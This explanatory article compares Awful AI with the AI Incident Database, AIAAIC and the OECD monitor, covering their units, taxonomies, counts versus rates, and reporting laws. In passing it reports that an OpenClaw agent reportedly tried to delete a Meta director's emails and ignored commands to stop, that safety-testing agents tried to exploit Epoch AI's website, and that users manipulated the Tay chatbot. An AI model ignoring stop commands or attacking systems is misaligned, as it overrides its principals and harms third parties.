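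The new cases that students submitted to the database were still awaiting review nearly two weeks later, and some proposals to Awful AI have waited for years. A teacher could avoid the wait by having students fork the list and edit their own copy, which Dao's copyright waiver allows for everything he wrote.

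## How does it differ from the AI Incident Database and other later collections?

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, while Awful AI mostly collects systems and practices. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the database in late 2018, some months after Dao's list went online. McGregor (2026) recalls in his workshop slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, that the database started as "a humble spreadsheet". The Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and civil-society groups, supported it at first, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

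*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) took aviation as one model. Aviation databases record both accidents and incidents, which are events that could have become accidents. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns someone first. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor credits such records with much of the industry's progress on safety.

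His other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software security flaws, which then had 141,076 entries and no equivalent in AI. Each flaw has a number, so companies and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one and can attach their own ratings to it.

The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and files every report about it under that number. Anyone can submit a link to a report, which may be a news story, a trade article or an academic paper. Incident 3, on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident because accounts often conflict, and because more reports contain more of the words that a user might search for. The database stores the full text of the reports, and users can search all of it. In 2020 a search for "translate" found 40 reports, including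 one about a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them".

The database leaves classification to outside groups, partly because the Partnership's members disagreed so much. They once considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but couldn't agree on whether anyone should improve the technology for use on people. So McGregor let each group add its own taxonomy, or set of categories, and let users filter by whichever they prefer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies types of harm, and another taxonomy covers technical causes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the incidents.

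### McGregor's objections to lists

McGregor's paper criticises three earlier lists, by Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, because users must page through links to find anything relevant, the lists are not comprehensive archives, and each represents one person's view. The paper doesn't mention Awful AI, so these objections apply to Dao's list only because it is the same kind of list.

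The complaint about searching matters less for a single page, which readers can search in a browser, though this finds only words that Dao or a contributor used. A search for "Hitler" finds nothing on Awful AI, while in the database it leads to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The complaint about archiving is stronger, because Awful AI links to its sources rather than keeping copies, so an entry loses its evidence when a link stops working.

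The objection about individual viewpoints now applies to the AI Incident Database too. Its *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the roughly 1,600 incident numbers it had assigned by the end of July 2026. His interests therefore shape the collection, much as Dao's shape Awful AI. Still, readers who doubt Atherton's summary of an incident can read the stored reports, and other groups can classify the incident differently.

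### Tay in both collections

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Awful AI's entry on Tay, "Racist Chat Bots", has a one-line summary, one sentence of detail and a link to a Guardian article. Dao gives no date and doesn't mention that Microsoft took the bot down.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page has 28 reports, published between 2016 and 2020. They include Microsoft's apology, which the database labels as a response to the incident, and later articles on Tay's brief return and on its successor, Zo. Wired blames the public in its headline, while the designer Caroline Sinders blames bad design in her essay. Some of the reports add no evidence, such as a Wikipedia article and several round-ups of chatbot failures.

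The classifications are less impressive than the reports. Four taxonomies cover Tay. One classifies the incident under all three of its broad types of failure, which does little to narrow down the cause. It also rates Tay's autonomy as "medium", meaning that a human oversees what the system does, even though Tay posted its own tweets. The main record dates the incident to 24 March, but CSET's later taxonomy says 23 March.

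McGregor's 2026 slides use Tay as an example of a security incident, in which people attack an AI system. That label suggests protecting chatbots from manipulation. Dao lists Tay under discrimination and says that it learned from Twitter, which draws attention to the people its messages insulted. Dao's sentence may be enough for a reader who has never heard of Tay, but an engineer who wants to avoid repeating the failure needs the reports.

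The database's wording is also more cautious. It originally gave incidents no titles, because the facts often change and the Partnership's members would have struggled to agree on wording. The database later titled Tay's incident "TayBot", and in the newer title on its *Taybot* page, the bot "allegedly" posted offensive content. The caution is excessive here, since Microsoft apologised for the tweets, but similar caution would have improved several of Awful AI's entries, such as the one on COMPAS.

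### Applications and events

Some entries on Awful AI don't describe a specific event. Palantir's entry only describes the company, and DeepGestalt's concerns a possible future misuse. An entry in an incident database would need details of what happened, when and to whom.

The database has a separate category, "issue", for some of these worries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An Uber test car that ran red lights without hitting anyone therefore counts as an incident.

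Self-driving cars have no entry on Awful AI, but at least nine of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 involved robotaxis. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one Waymo car reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and another blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Events like these are easy to record because they have a place, a date and usually a known operator.

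The distinction isn't absolute, since Awful AI includes a few single events, such as the killing of an Iranian scientist with an AI-controlled gun, and the database includes disinformation campaigns that continue for months. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) treats catalogues of controversial AI systems as separate from incident reports. It suggests linking the reports to registries of AI systems, so that researchers could follow a system from its introduction to its failures.

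The choice of unit affects what a collection is useful for. Awful AI has one main entry on hiring tools, "Sexist Recruiting", which is mostly about Amazon's program. The AI Incident Database has more recent cases, including an allegation from January 2026 that tools made by Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. That complaint is about secrecy rather than sexism, so a reader who relied on Dao's heading might not think to look for it. Awful AI is more useful for finding uses of AI that people object to in principle, before anything has gone wrong.

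### Three other collections

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, grew out of Pownall's list. It is closer to Awful AI because it includes controversies, which a system can cause without a specific accident. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

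The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which relies on automation instead of volunteers. It scans news articles, groups those about the same event and uses AI to label each event as an incident or a hazard. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, which is a very broad test. In November 2026 the hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

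The now-lapsed map Where in the World is AI? showed both helpful and harmful systems. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) counted more than 400 examples on the map and more than 850 in AIAAIC.

| Collection | Unit | Who decides | Inclusion rule | Latest size | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awful AI | Mostly a product, system or practice | Dao | None written | 61 entries (March 2026) | Between November 2024 and early 2025 |
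| AI Incident Database | Event | Two editors | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI is implicated | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Its reviewers | Criteria in a user guide | More than 850 (2022) | Active in 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Event in the news | Software | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | About 18,935 (November 2026) | November 2026 |
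| Where in the World is AI? | AI system, helpful or harmful | The map's compilers | Not known | More than 400 (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) | Lapsed |

The OECD monitor's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's highest number, but it includes warnings and predictions and can count the same news twice. For example, it listed two hazards dated 12 September 2026, one about AI company leaders calling for slower development and another about two of the same leaders committing to it.

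The AI Incident Database is more up to date than Awful AI, as two widely reported events from February 2026 show. An AI agent running on the program OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. Five days later, a US strike hit a primary school in Iran, and reports implicated an AI-enabled targeting system. The AI Incident Database added both events in its May-to-July batch, at least two months after they happened. Awful AI had neither in early March. That alone would mean little so soon after the events, but its latest listed event was from December 2023.

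The database can also be quicker to add cases. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing company tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and by mid-November the database had listed it as Incident 1828. The OECD's software is faster still and adds news within days.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database over three months rose by almost 50 per cent in under a year, but this does not mean that AI became that much more harmful. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025. The database added 108 in the following three months, according to Atherton's roundup of February 2026, and 148 between May and July 2026.

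One reason is that incidents can be added to the database long after they happen. The May-to-July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. It also has at least fifteen incidents from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. His search was useful because international media had missed many of them, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more such incidents than its neighbours.

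The amount of AI in use matters as well. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms recorded.

The number of self-driving car crashes added to the database each year can double even as the risk per mile halves. Suppose the cars travel 10 million miles in a year and crash ten times per million miles. If the database records a fifth of the 100 crashes, it gains 20 incidents. The next year the cars travel 40 million miles but crash only five times per million. That makes 200 crashes and, at the same recording rate, 40 incidents.

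McGregor makes this point in his slides, noting that self-driving cars are becoming more common and also safer per mile. Analysts can adjust for how much the cars are driven because companies and regulators measure mileage. For chatbots or hiring programs, outsiders rarely know how many people use a system, let alone how often it harms someone. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news, and says that share has fallen. But more articles about new products would lower the share even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

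Awful AI is even less able to show a trend, since it rarely dates its entries.

### Gaps in the databases

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public sources such as news stories, lawsuits and company statements, so harms that no reporter or lawyer notices are usually missing. For example, someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved.

Even well-known cases can be hard to record. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. The database counts the scandal as one incident, though an editor could count thousands, one for each family. Its editors have proposed grouping repeated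 failures of the same system as "variants" under the first known case.

Dates in the database can look more precise than the evidence allows. Atherton's roundup dates a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the British money expert Martin Lewis to 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder, and gives no date for a few other incidents.

Causes are harder still to establish, because an editor must judge that the harm wouldn't have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues say that this is sometimes impossible to know, even for the company that built the system, because its logs may be incomplete or lost. The taxonomy of technical causes therefore marks each judgement as "known" or "potential". But in 2024 it covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents, and CSET's taxonomy of harms covered 214, so a user who filtered by either would have missed most of the database.

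In 2022, Turri and Dzombak compared the information fields in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and Where in the World is AI? They found plenty of information about where incidents happened and in which industry, but little about causes, effects or responses. An engineer who knows only that a program failed in a hospital can't tell whether to change the training data, the model or the way doctors use it. Turri and Dzombak recommended recording changes to a system over time, such as retraining, and letting staff report failures anonymously. Aviation has a similar confidential system, with more than a million reports. The AI Incident Database now has a place for company responses, as Tay's page shows, but it still depends on what companies choose to publish.

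The OECD's automation creates its own errors. The summary of a November 2026 item about cybercrime in Hyderabad attributes "significant financial fraud" to AI-assisted hacking, but the explanation below it classifies the case as a hazard because no actual harm has occurred. A human editor would probably have noticed the contradiction, but few organisations could pay people to check almost 19,000 items.

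### Legal duties to report

Companies often know the most about their own failures but have a strong reason not to write them down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points out that a detailed internal account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence in a lawsuit. He had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data, but says they largely have not.

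The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell national authorities about "serious" incidents involving their systems, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that both laws cover only the gravest cases, and that no infrastructure yet existed to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale. Most of the harms in these collections, from a biased hiring tool to a faked celebrity advertisement, would probably not be serious enough to require a report under either law. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.
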